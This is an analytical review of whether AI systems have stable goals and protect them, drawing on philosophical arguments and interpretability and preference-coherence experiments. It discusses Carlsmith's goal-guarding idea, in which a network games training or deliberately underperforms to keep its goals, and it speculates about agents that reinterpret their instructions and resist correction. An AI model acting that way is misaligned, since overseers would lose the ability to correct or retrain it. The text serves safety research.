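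The searching program stores its goal and still fails to protect it. To protect it, the program would need to recognize that its behaviour depends on the objective, foresee how the magnet would affect its later runs, and judge those runs by its present objective. An agent with an implicit goal would need the same abilities, but it has no written objective to examine.

However, an agent may not need a description of its goal to protect it if it can compare possible futures. A person can turn down a job because she dislikes the sort of person it would make her, even if she can't list her values. Likewise, a chess program with a scoring routine could play out games between its present version and a proposed new one, and reject the new version if it reached positions that the routine scored badly. The table program can't do this because it has no way to compare anything.

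It is harder for an agent to foresee the effect of a change when its goal is spread across many parts of the system. In the program that considers its pieces one by one, the weight on aggressive moves helps it in the endgame and also brings the queen out early. An agent that adjusted such a weight to improve one skill could change a goal without noticing. For this reason, Omohundro expects capable systems to study themselves closely before making changes, but even careful study can lead to mistakes.

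A system may not even judge its actions by its present goal. It might instead learn to predict how satisfied it will be after each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. It would then resemble the hedonistic agent. It has no stored utility function to rewrite, but it could satisfy itself by changing whatever produces the satisfaction.

An agent that has a wrong model of its own goal can destroy the goal by trying to protect it. Suppose a robot mouse has always found its cheese in the top right-hand corner, but would follow the cheese if somebody moved it. The mouse studies its record to work out its goal. Like an outside observer, it can't tell from the record whether it seeks the cheese or the corner. It concludes that its goal is to reach the corner, and stores this as a utility function. Reaching the corner then becomes its actual goal, so it goes there wherever the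 cheese is and resists correction.

The agent could have reduced this risk by first simulating what it would do in a maze where the cheese had moved. But Dennis (2020) points out in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself. So even an agent that avoids every action it believes would change its utility function might still change it by accident.

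### Whether capable systems need one fixed goal

An agent with a goal worth protecting would try to keep it, but the preservation argument does not explain how the agent came to have such a goal. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect a capable system to have a single fixed goal that governs all its other reasoning, as a wrapper around its abilities. People can plan towards almost any end, and they do so for many purposes without one goal that directs them all. Their goals change over the years, and they often welcome this. Humans still became far more capable than other apes.

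An agent's goals may start out unstable and become stable later. An agent that often changes direction wastes effort undoing its own work, so selection or training may favour more stable versions. The agent may also stabilise its own goals. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and she keeps switching a machine on as a human and off as a werewolf. Each self would gain by chaining up or curing the other. The two could instead agree on a compromise and become one agent that pursues it.

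This makes it plausible that some stable goal will emerge, but it does not favour the agent's current goal. Human Alice has about four weeks a month to build a cage, so she will probably win, but a werewolf who worked faster could lock the human out. The answer also assumes that each Alice judges the future by her own present goal and understands what her other self will do. A system with only habits would keep switching the machine on and off. There is also no theorem that every agent will reform itself in this way. An agent that accepts any good enough result may have no reason to become a maximizer.

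A system might also use its existing values to decide how to change them. Someone who tries to be kind and honest may find that these values don't tell her which charity to support. She might adopt a more general moral theory for such decisions, but reject its advice when it tells her to lie to a friend. She uses her old values both to choose the theory and to limit when she follows it. If a trained network similarly has many values that apply in different situations, it would be a mistake to look for the one goal that it protects, even if each value helps preserve itself.

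Richard Loosemore, an AI developer, went further and proposed a design in which no single goal controls the system. He argued that many weak constraints acting together would make a system's motivation more stable than one utility function could. He compared planning in such a system to a neural network running in reverse. A few abstract ideas activate increasingly detailed ones, while as much information about the context as possible influences the developing plan.

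This might be stable, unlike the searching program, where one minus sign reverses everything. If a thousand constraints each contribute a little to a decision, reversing ten of them will seldom change it. The maze table stored in three copies was robust for a similar reason. This kind of stability needs no self-knowledge, so a system with an implicit goal can have it. But it protects only against scattered faults. Retraining can shift all thousand constraints a little in the same direction, and if they all came from the same misleading examples, they will all be wrong.

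Critics of Loosemore's proposal replied that a system can have a utility function that its programmers never wrote and don't know. This is true of every system if it only means that an observer can fit a utility function to the system's behavior, but in that sense it implies very little about whether the system would protect its goals. A route planner acts as if shorter journeys had higher utility, but nobody expects it to try to get new roads built, and it would not resist an update that made it prefer scenic routes. Omohundro's argument assumes an agent that uses its preferences to evaluate changes to itself, and fitting a utility function to an agent's behavior does not show that the agent does this.

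### Agents that revise their final goals

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argued in 2020 that a fully autonomous system would be able to change even its final goal. As Dennis reports his view, the system would be guided by its values, which are of a higher order than its goals and give them their force. Totschnig also doubts that a superintelligent system could hold a completely rigid idea of a goal, since a system clever enough to outwit humanity in order to make paper clips would presumably also ask what paper clips are for.

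Dennis agrees that such rigidity is hard to imagine in a superintelligent system, but she is not convinced that it is impossible. She suggests that what Totschnig describes could be programmed with a hierarchy of utility functions, with "serve humanity" above "maximize paper clips". When the system judges that there are enough paper clips, the higher function selects a new lower one. Dennis expects Totschnig to object that the top function still never changes. She replies that many people would call such a system fully autonomous anyway, because it would adopt and drop goals so flexibly.

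Whether the system's goal is stable depends on the level at which we describe it. An observer who had seen it make only paper clips would think its final goal had changed when it stopped. Everitt and colleagues' theorem would apply to the top-level function. The same distinction matters for systems that learn what people want. If such a system has a fixed goal of satisfying human wishes and revises its beliefs about them, learning serves its goal. But if learning replaces the utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

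Dennis also rejects the claim that a rational agent would never deliberately change its goal. Real systems have limited time and memory, so they may choose a good enough action that they can find quickly, or a safe action over a risky one with a higher expected utility. Suppose a chess program accepts the first plan it finds that should bring at least 200 wins a year. It now wins 219 games a year, and it finds an upgrade that would add draughts to its goal and reduce its chess wins to 205. The program would accept the upgrade because 205 wins still meets its threshold, although a program that maximized chess wins would refuse.

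The example supports Dennis's view that intelligence alone does not guarantee a fixed goal. But the program still refuses any upgrade that it expects to leave it with fewer than 200 wins, so it would not give up chess. Its limited rationality therefore weakens the protection of its goal but does not remove it. Dennis adds that one can describe such methods as approximations to a more complicated utility function. On that description, the program's goal was always to win enough games, and the upgrade did not affect it.

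### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality, which concerns taking the means to one's ends, requires agents to preserve their goals. They accept that keeping a goal is usually rational, because it usually makes the agent more likely to achieve it. But they claim that an agent does nothing instrumentally irrational by abandoning its goal.

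According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an agent does not violate the requirement to take means to its ends merely by changing those ends. The paper gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal, so she never failed to act on a goal she had at the time.

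One could object that Ronya should have counted Tuesday's refusal on Monday. If she wanted to minimize the number of times she turned down cake, she would fail once by abandoning the goal and never by keeping it. Southan answers that this failure does not count against her, because she no longer has the goal when it happens. The disagreement is over which goal to use in evaluating the future, which is also how the agents in Everitt and colleagues' table differ. Ronya is not hedonistic, though, because a hedonistic agent seeks a goal that is easy to satisfy, whereas she merely has no objection to losing the one she has.

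One reader of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* thought the dispute was only about words. Gandhi cared so much about avoiding murder that he would have refused a pill that turned him into a murderer. If "having a goal" means caring in that way, agents with goals will protect them. If a "goal" can be something an agent drops without objection, we still need to know whether powerful machines will care about things as Gandhi did. Another critic similarly argued that if a goal is whatever mechanism makes a system choose the actions it expects to produce a certain result, the same mechanism will make it reject a decision to abandon the goal.

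These replies seem right about what such a system would do, though they don't settle what rationality requires. They also imply that an observer who attributes implicit goals from behaviour has to consider how the system responds to a chance to change itself. If Ronya knew on Monday that the cake was coming and gave up her goal for no reason, this is evidence that on Monday she did not care whether she ate cake on Tuesday, and only tended to accept cake when she saw it. So the claim that a system with a lasting implicit goal will protect it is partly a matter of definition. It is harder to establish whether a particular system has such a goal.

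### Protecting a goal during training

The agents discussed so far could choose whether to change, but during training people change a network whether or not it agrees. Carlsmith examines the idea that a network could protect its goals by doing what training rewards, so that training is less likely to alter them. This matters most for a network that has goals about the world after training and expects to have enough power then to make the wait worthwhile.

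Carlsmith's goal-guarding hypothesis is the claim that this strategy would work, and he distinguishes two versions. In the extreme version, which he calls the crystallization hypothesis, the network's goals basically stop changing once it starts to pursue reward for this purpose. In the looser version, they change somewhat, but little enough that the strategy is still worthwhile. For example, training might turn a network whose goal is to make paper clips into one whose goal is to make blue paper clips. If the changed network uses a tenth of its resources on paint, it would still make 90 paper clips instead of 100, which is much better than none by the standard of the original goal.

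The argument for crystallization is that the network is already trying as hard as it can to earn reward, so training can improve only its skill. This argument is strongest if the network stores its goal separately from its skills. Carlsmith doubts that goals and skills separate so neatly. He imagines that a trillionaire offers an altruist a fortune to stack bricks in the desert for a million years, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at it. The altruist stacks as well as he can so that the machine will leave his values alone. But he may come to love well-stacked bricks and be disgusted by badly stacked ones, because such feelings are part of what makes someone good at stacking.

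An implicit goal is more exposed to this process than a stored one. If the same habits and patterns of attention produce both the network's skill and its goal, training cannot improve the skill without affecting the goal. But the effect may be limited. Carlsmith thinks an animal rights activist who worked on a factory farm under such a machine might become callous towards the animals around her and still give her wages to animal charities.

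Even a goal stored in a separate slot might not be safe from training. Carlsmith credits Grace with the observation that many different goals would give a network the same reason to earn reward. Training could replace the goal of making paper clips with the goal of making staples, and the network would behave exactly as before. Because the reward does not depend on which of these goals the network has, it protects none of them. If the network could predict that its goal would be replaced, it might have no reason to cooperate with training.

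Carlsmith also considers what he calls introspective methods. A network could regularly check whether it still wanted paper clips and deliberately perform badly if it did not. Any change to the goal would then reduce its reward, so training would tend to avoid such changes. He thinks this would be hard, because the check would have to detect tiny changes and training might remove the check. A network with an implicit goal also has no stored goal to check. It could instead check how it answers "What do you want?", but training might change what the network does without changing that answer.

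### Agents that reinterpret their goals

A language model acting as an agent usually has both explicit and implicit goals. Its current task is explicit because the user's instruction is in the text the model reads as it works. Its tendency to follow instructions comes from its trained weights and may not be stated anywhere.

Reasoning could connect the two. Developers train these agents to ask what a subtask is for, because an agent that misunderstands the purpose of a step often wastes effort. An agent can ask the same question about the user's task, and then ask why it should do what the user asks. It cannot look up the answer, so it has to form a theory. It might conclude that its goal is to follow instructions, and later that nothing requires it to follow *everybody's* instructions. If it has long-term memory, it could store this conclusion and act on it in later tasks.

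An agent that reaches such a conclusion may also realize that its goals compete for time and that later reasoning could change them again. It would then have a reason to rank them and prevent further reinterpretation, which is close to what Omohundro predicted. The result may be useful to the agent's developers if it fixes its goals while it still understands them as they intended. But if it first reconsiders what its goals are, it could end up like the robot mouse, protecting a mistaken account of its own behaviour.

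It is uncertain whether training would prevent an agent from changing goals. An agent that abandons its task halfway earns no reward, which discourages such changes. But training also rewards agents for thinking carefully about what an instruction means. And once an agent has stopped changing goals in the situations that training covers, training no longer strengthens its habit of keeping them, so the habit may be only just strong enough for those situations.

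An agent can also reason about a goal without changing it. A person can ask whether thirst is worth having and remain thirsty, and a language model may similarly keep its tendency to follow instructions because developers have trained it so heavily. But people on hunger strike have reasoned their way to a goal that overrides their drive to eat, and some have died for it. A language-model agent might likewise act on a stored conclusion whenever it conflicted with the agent's trained tendency to follow instructions.

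## Experiments that look for goals inside trained networks

Whether retraining would change a network's goal along with its skills depends partly on how the network holds the goal. Researchers can investigate this using the network's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers it computes as it turns an input into an output. They can record these numbers, or overwrite some and let the network continue the computation.

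### Reading activations and changing them

The simplest kind of probe is linear. It gives each possible answer k a score by multiplying every activation by a weight and adding up the results:

score<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> · g

Here g is the list of activations and w<sub>k</sub> is the list of weights for answer k. Suppose a probe uses two activations to predict whether the cheese in a maze is to the left or the right. If its trained weights are (1, −1) for "left" and (−1, 1) for "right", the activations (3, 1) give "left" a score of 2 and "right" a score of −2, so the probe predicts "left".

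A probe may succeed because it has learned to work out the answer itself. A large enough probe could find the shortest route in a picture of a maze, even though the route isn't marked. Researchers therefore keep their probes small and train a second probe on the network's raw input. If the probe that reads the activations does much better than the one that reads the input, the network has probably done most of the computation.

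Even then, the network may not use the information. A passenger can tell roughly how fast a car is going from the engine noise, but muffling the noise would not slow the car down. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched a language model for features (patterns in the activations) that respond to Portuguese. Many of the features they chose responded strongly to the right texts, but when the testers strengthened these features, only a few reliably made the model write in Portuguese. Four of the agents chose features that did not make it write in Portuguese on any of six prompts.

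Changing an activation and watching the behaviour is a stronger test, because it shows whether the activation affects what the network does. However, an edit might only push the network towards one particular output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to distinguish such an edit from one that changes the information the network uses, using language models that track a changing state through a series of operations. Suppose the state is 4 and a researcher changes the model's internal record of it to 6. If the model uses the edited state, it should continue with 9 when the next operation is "add 3" and with 12 when it is "double". An edit that only favoured the answer 9 would produce 9 both times. In the experiment, the models computed correctly from the edited state, even though the input text still showed the old one.

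By the same standard, if an edit gives a network a new goal, the network should make different moves in different mazes, each suited to that goal.

### A coin at the end of every level

The best-known early experiments looked mainly at behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the character generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

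An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, an agent with the usual training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference. When it missed a coin, it kept running straight ahead.

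"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" fit this behaviour equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The character reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The network's critic had learned something else. In this training method, one part of the network, the actor, chooses the moves, while the critic estimates how much reward will follow, which guides the actor's learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, and they did not change significantly when a coin was visible. These estimates are the closest thing in this network to a written objective. But after training, the actor chooses its moves without using them, so they are not an explicitly represented goal, just as the comment at the top of the table program in the maze is not.

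When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the character became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level were enough to make an agent seek coins anywhere.

In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, and sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the on-screen pictures of the keys it was carrying.

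The coin experiment suggests at most one goal, which is to move right. The agent's behavior could equally come from a habit of moving right and skills for getting past obstacles. The researchers also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, but to paths they had generated in a small grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For paths from a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The candidate goals were single squares, so this calculation does not show whether moving right is a goal or a habit.

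### Cheese and the top right-hand corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner, which showed that the network had learned to reach the corner rather than the cheese. They trained other networks with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger region around the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During its training, the cheese was always within the top right five-by-five squares of a grid of up to 25 by 25.

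This network was less consistent. The researchers examined more than 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often. Using three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, the researchers predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent. The straight-line distance from the point of divergence to the cheese still helped predict the outcome after they allowed for the number of steps. The length of the walk alone would not explain this, so seeing the cheese nearby seems to attract the mouse.

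The researchers concentrated on a layer of the network with 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. They looked at pictures of the channels and found eleven that were active where the cheese was. To test these, they copied the eleven channels' activations from one maze into the network while it was solving another. If the cheese was in a different place in the first maze, the network's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent. Even a perfect result would be well below 100 per cent, because the same move is often right for two different cheese positions and the cheese sometimes doesn't affect the network's move.

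A much smaller edit, setting one activation in one channel to a large positive value, often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. The researchers measured their control by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At those values, the mouse would follow a direct path of ten moves about 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of the time respectively, so the control was only partial. It was weaker for squares far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's position.

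The researchers also recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a "top-right vector" in a similar way, by comparing mazes whose open squares extended to different heights. Adding it drew the mouse towards the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

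Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The two vectors work independently, which suggests that the network's attractions to cheese and to the corner depend on at least partly separate mechanisms. Describing the network as having two goals reflects this separation. A single goal, such as "go to the cheese if it is near, and otherwise to the corner", could describe the same behaviour but would not show the separation.

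It is less clear that the eleven channels represent a goal, because they record where the cheese is, which is more like a belief. If an engineer moved the exit on the searching program's map, the program would go to the wrong place, but its objective would still award ten points for reaching the exit. Editing one of the cheese channels could similarly make the network detect cheese that is not there. Subtracting the cheese vector looks more like removing a desire, but the researchers found it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

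The results also fall between the predictions of goal realism and goal reductionism. A single edit redirected the mouse in many mazes, as it should if the network has a slot for its goal. But the edit worked poorly for many squares, and several parts of the network tracked the cheese.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

A network that plans must at least represent what it is going to do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network's designers gave it no model for predicting the results of its moves.

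The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, or "never" if that would not happen. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, and it did far better than a probe given the board itself. When the researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some examples the network dropped a blocked route or sent a box to a different target. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the player stand still for five turns before starting.

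To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which the player could push the last box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations for the first square of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random weights of similar size.

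| Layer edited | Player takes the long path | Same, random weights | Box takes the long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random weights varied greatly between sets, but the trained probes did better in every column. The researchers specified only the beginning of the long route, and the network had to fill in the rest, so it is unlikely that the edits merely forced a few moves.

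These experiments show that the network represents a plan and acts on it, but not that it represents the goal the plan serves. The edits changed how the network solved each level, but it still put boxes onto targets. The decoded arrows include temporary subgoals, such as getting one box to one target. But the board already shows where the targets are, and a search that always works backward from them needs no separate statement that boxes belong there. The final goal could be built into the search procedure, just as the early queen moves of Cummins's piece-by-piece chess program come from its search order and scoring routine together.

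Unlike the fixed-rule chess program, the network reached the same result another way when the edits blocked its usual route. The plans are therefore evidence that the network is goal-directed, but they don't show whether it stores its goal.

### Classifiers for goal-directedness

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers to detect whether a system is goal-directed at all, rather than to find a particular goal. Classifiers need labelled examples, and there is no agreed list of systems with and without goals, so Xu and Rivera labelled each policy by how they had produced it. Some policies chose an action at random for each state. Others were optimal, or nearly optimal, for a randomly chosen reward function. A third group was optimal for a sparse reward function, which gives rewards in only a few places.

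They define the goal-directedness of a policy π as a ratio:

G(π) = P(π | optimized for a reward) / P(π | chosen at random)

If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both kinds and gives π a probability c of being an optimized policy, this ratio equals c / (1 − c) by Bayes' rule. A policy with c = 0.8 therefore has a goal-directedness of 4.

The simplest experiment involved generating 10,000 small worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and solving half of them. The most useful clue for identifying optimized policies was that they less often chose actions that left them in the same state. The number of other states within reach also helped. Classifiers given the same clues could not reliably distinguish sparse rewards from dense ones.

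Xu and Rivera also tried a game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. A classifier learned to separate policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense rewards, but it was unclear what it had detected. When they changed 70 to 80 actions in policies trained to play the game, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the policies received about the same rating as before. They considered the taxi tests inconclusive.

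In their last experiment, they fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems. In one version, the training signal came from every token (a word or part of a word) in the text, and in others from just ten tokens or one. A classifier that had learned to distinguish the every-token models from the one-token models, using their activations on one set of problems, also correctly ordered models trained on another set by the number of tokens that supplied the signal.

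The labels are based on the assumption that optimizing a policy for a reward makes it goal-directed, and that a sparser reward makes it more so. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, they record a system's purpose, which may differ from its goal. The table program would be labeled goal-directed if somebody had filled it in by solving the maze. Every policy in the small worlds is such a table, so any goal the classifier detects there must be implicit. The labels for the language models also depend on the assumption that a training signal from fewer tokens resembles a reward in fewer places. The classifier may only be detecting traces of one way of training. Even a perfect classifier of this sort would not identify which goal a system has.

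### A language model in a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses behavioural tests and probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model saw a grid drawn in text and chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. The prompt told the model to get from the square marked A to the one marked G in as few steps as possible, so the experiment does not show where a goal comes from when nobody has stated one.

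The researchers compared each move with the optimal moves found by A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. The model's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest. All its moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6 per cent were in the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

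When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that training led the model to associate keys with progress. The prompt also explained in detail how keys and doors work, which may have drawn attention to the key.

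The researchers then probed the model's activations just before and just after it wrote out its reasoning about a move. One type of probe used the activations and a square's coordinates to predict what the square contained. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe got only 39.1 per cent of squares right, but a small neural network got 75.7 per cent. Depending on the size of the grid, the neural network correctly labelled the agent's square in 72 to 100 per cent of cases and the goal's square in 83 to 99 per cent. It also gave these labels to many neighbouring squares, but its single best guess for each location was less than two steps away on average, even in the largest grids.

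Another probe had to produce the model's next ten moves all at once, so it could not use the earlier moves in its output to predict the later ones.

| What the probe had to read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | about 75% correct | about 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | wrong by 3.2 steps on average | wrong by 2.7 steps on average |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
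| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | lower |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25 per cent of the time and all five moves about 0.1 per cent of the time. After reasoning, the model seems to hold less information about the map and the longer plan, and more about the next move. We would expect this if the model has usually chosen its move by the time it stops reasoning.

The researchers also found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the grid decoded from the model, so some failures may come from false beliefs rather than a weak goal. However, the real grid explained the moves better overall. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 86.9 per cent of moves were optimal in the real grid and 82.5 per cent in the decoded one, so the decoded grid must leave out some of what guided the model.

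The researchers edited the model's activations by copying in activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, both when they copied the activations for the text of the grid and when they copied those just before the answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The experiment confirms that the model uses the position of the goal, but it doesn't identify a structure that stores that position.

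### Transplanting a subgoal

More recent experiments on language models have had mixed results. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe measured fairly well how committed a model was to its next action (rank correlation 0.77). But adding a pattern associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern of the same size. This failure is weak evidence against a stored intention, because the researchers knew of no pattern that would steer this model, so they could not check that their method worked.

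Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with programming tasks that have several parts. They found that a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in the text to another, encode which part of the task the model will do next. They could decode plain English descriptions from these heads, such as that the model is checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they transplanted the encoding into a task in a different programming language, the model carried out the same operation using different code. An edit that only made certain words more likely could not easily have this effect.

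This nearly meets the definition of an explicitly represented goal, but the goal covers only the next step. Sen Sharma and colleagues describe how such a model could pursue the whole task without encoding the overall goal internally. The model would repeatedly reread the instructions, compare them with the work already in the text, and do what remains. If this account is right, the text stores the overall goal, and the model needs to encode only the next step.

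### Stored and implicit goals in these networks

The transplanted subgoals are the strongest evidence for stored goals, followed by the subgoals in the Sokoban plans. The networks build both kinds of subgoal while running, just as Cummins's goal-building chess program builds DEPLOY THE QUEEN during a game. So neither is a permanent objective that a network protects or loses.

The small-world policies are only tables, so their goals are better described as implicit. The Sokoban network's goal of getting boxes onto targets can reasonably be described the same way, at least provisionally, because the network pursues it by different routes and the experiments identified no structure that encodes it. In CoinRun, the actor's behaviour departed from the critic's estimates, but this is weaker evidence of an implicit goal because a habit of moving right would also explain it.

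The maze network and the language model in the grid fit both descriptions. In each, researchers found a record of the goal's location, which a system could combine with either a stored objective or a built-in tendency to approach that location. To tell these apart, a researcher could look for an edit that makes the maze network move away from cheese while still detecting it correctly. If the same edit worked in many maze layouts, that would be good evidence that the network stores an objective as well as the cheese's location.

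## Experiments on the consistency of language models' choices

Researchers can look for a language model's goals without examining its activations. They can ask it thousands of questions about which of two outcomes it prefers, then check whether one utility function explains its answers. Because they list the outcomes beforehand, they can't make the model look consistent by redescribing them afterwards, as we did for the coffee drinker's circular trades.

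### Fitting a utility function to choices between pairs

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a town should build a library, a playground or a car park. The model's answers vary, so she has it choose between two options at a time and asks each question 100 times. It chooses the library over the playground 67 times and the playground over the car park 67 times.

A standard way of analysing such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each outcome a score θ and assumes that

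P(i chosen over j) = e<sup>θ<sub>i</sub></sup> / (e<sup>θ<sub>i</sub></sup> + e<sup>θ<sub>j</sub></sup>)

Only the differences between scores matter, so the researcher can set the car park's score to 0. The playground's score is then about 0.69, because e<sup>0.69</sup> is about 2, and 2/(2 + 1) is 67 per cent. The library beats the playground by the same margin, so its score is about 1.39. Since e<sup>1.39</sup> is about 4, the predicted chance that the model will choose the library over the car park is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent.

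The researcher can now test this prediction. If the model chooses the library 80 times in 100, one utility function explains all its answers, but if it chooses the library only 50 times, no set of scores can match all three results. The test is harder to pass with more outcomes, because 50 scores, for example, must match the results for 1,225 pairs. As with the tea drinker, the scores need not exist anywhere inside the model.

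Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this approach on a large scale in *Utility Engineering*. They had language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510 in 30 categories, and fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices, which differs from Bradley–Terry mainly in assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues found the preferences to be transitive, and stable when the questions were repeated, and claimed that larger and more capable models are more coherent. Work of this kind has also found preferences that developers did not intend, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. If such a preference guided a model's actions, the model would have an unintended goal.

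Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models. The outcomes were policy proposals or numbers of lives saved among religious groups, animal species or nationalities. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices between pairs left out of the fit, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and type of outcome.

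A ranking can predict most of a model's choices even when some of the model's preferences are circular. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, and if nine of the outcomes formed three circles of three, a ranking could still predict 42 of the 45 choices, or 93 per cent, because it would mispredict only one pair in each circle. Zhou and Ackerman also tested for transitivity directly, and their models passed.

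### Improving an outcome step by step

If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer the first when the first gets better. Ajayi and colleagues tested this with 100 ladders, each with seven versions of one of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, ordered from least to most desirable. A ladder might start with a poisonous river, continue with one clean enough for swimming and end with one clean enough to drink from. The researchers compared every version with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times. A model passed for a given ladder and statement if it never chose a better version over the statement less often than a worse one.

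Across 16 combinations of model and settings, the average pass rate was 59.5 per cent. The models understood the ladders, because when they chose between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. In the river example, a model could prefer drinkable water to swimmable water, yet choose the swimmable river over a new hospital more often than it chose the drinkable river over the same hospital.

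The test is very strict about small dips. A model that chooses the river 2 times in 20 at the bottom of the ladder and 18 times in 20 at the top still fails if it chooses the river once less often at the fifth step than at the fourth. Many failures were probably this minor, since curves that never fall accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in the models' choices.

In another respect the test is lenient, because a model passes if it always chooses the hospital, however clean the river is. Such choices may be coherent, but they are no evidence that the model gives the river any weight. The table therefore also shows how often the researchers found a statistically clear trend. "Reasoning" means the model writes out its thoughts before it answers.

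| Model | Passes, no reasoning | Passes, with reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

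In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. Nano, the smallest model, did better with reasoning than the largest did without it, and the middle model beat the largest both with and without reasoning. These results count against a simple link between scale and coherence. However, developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues note that this makes the effect of scale hard to isolate.

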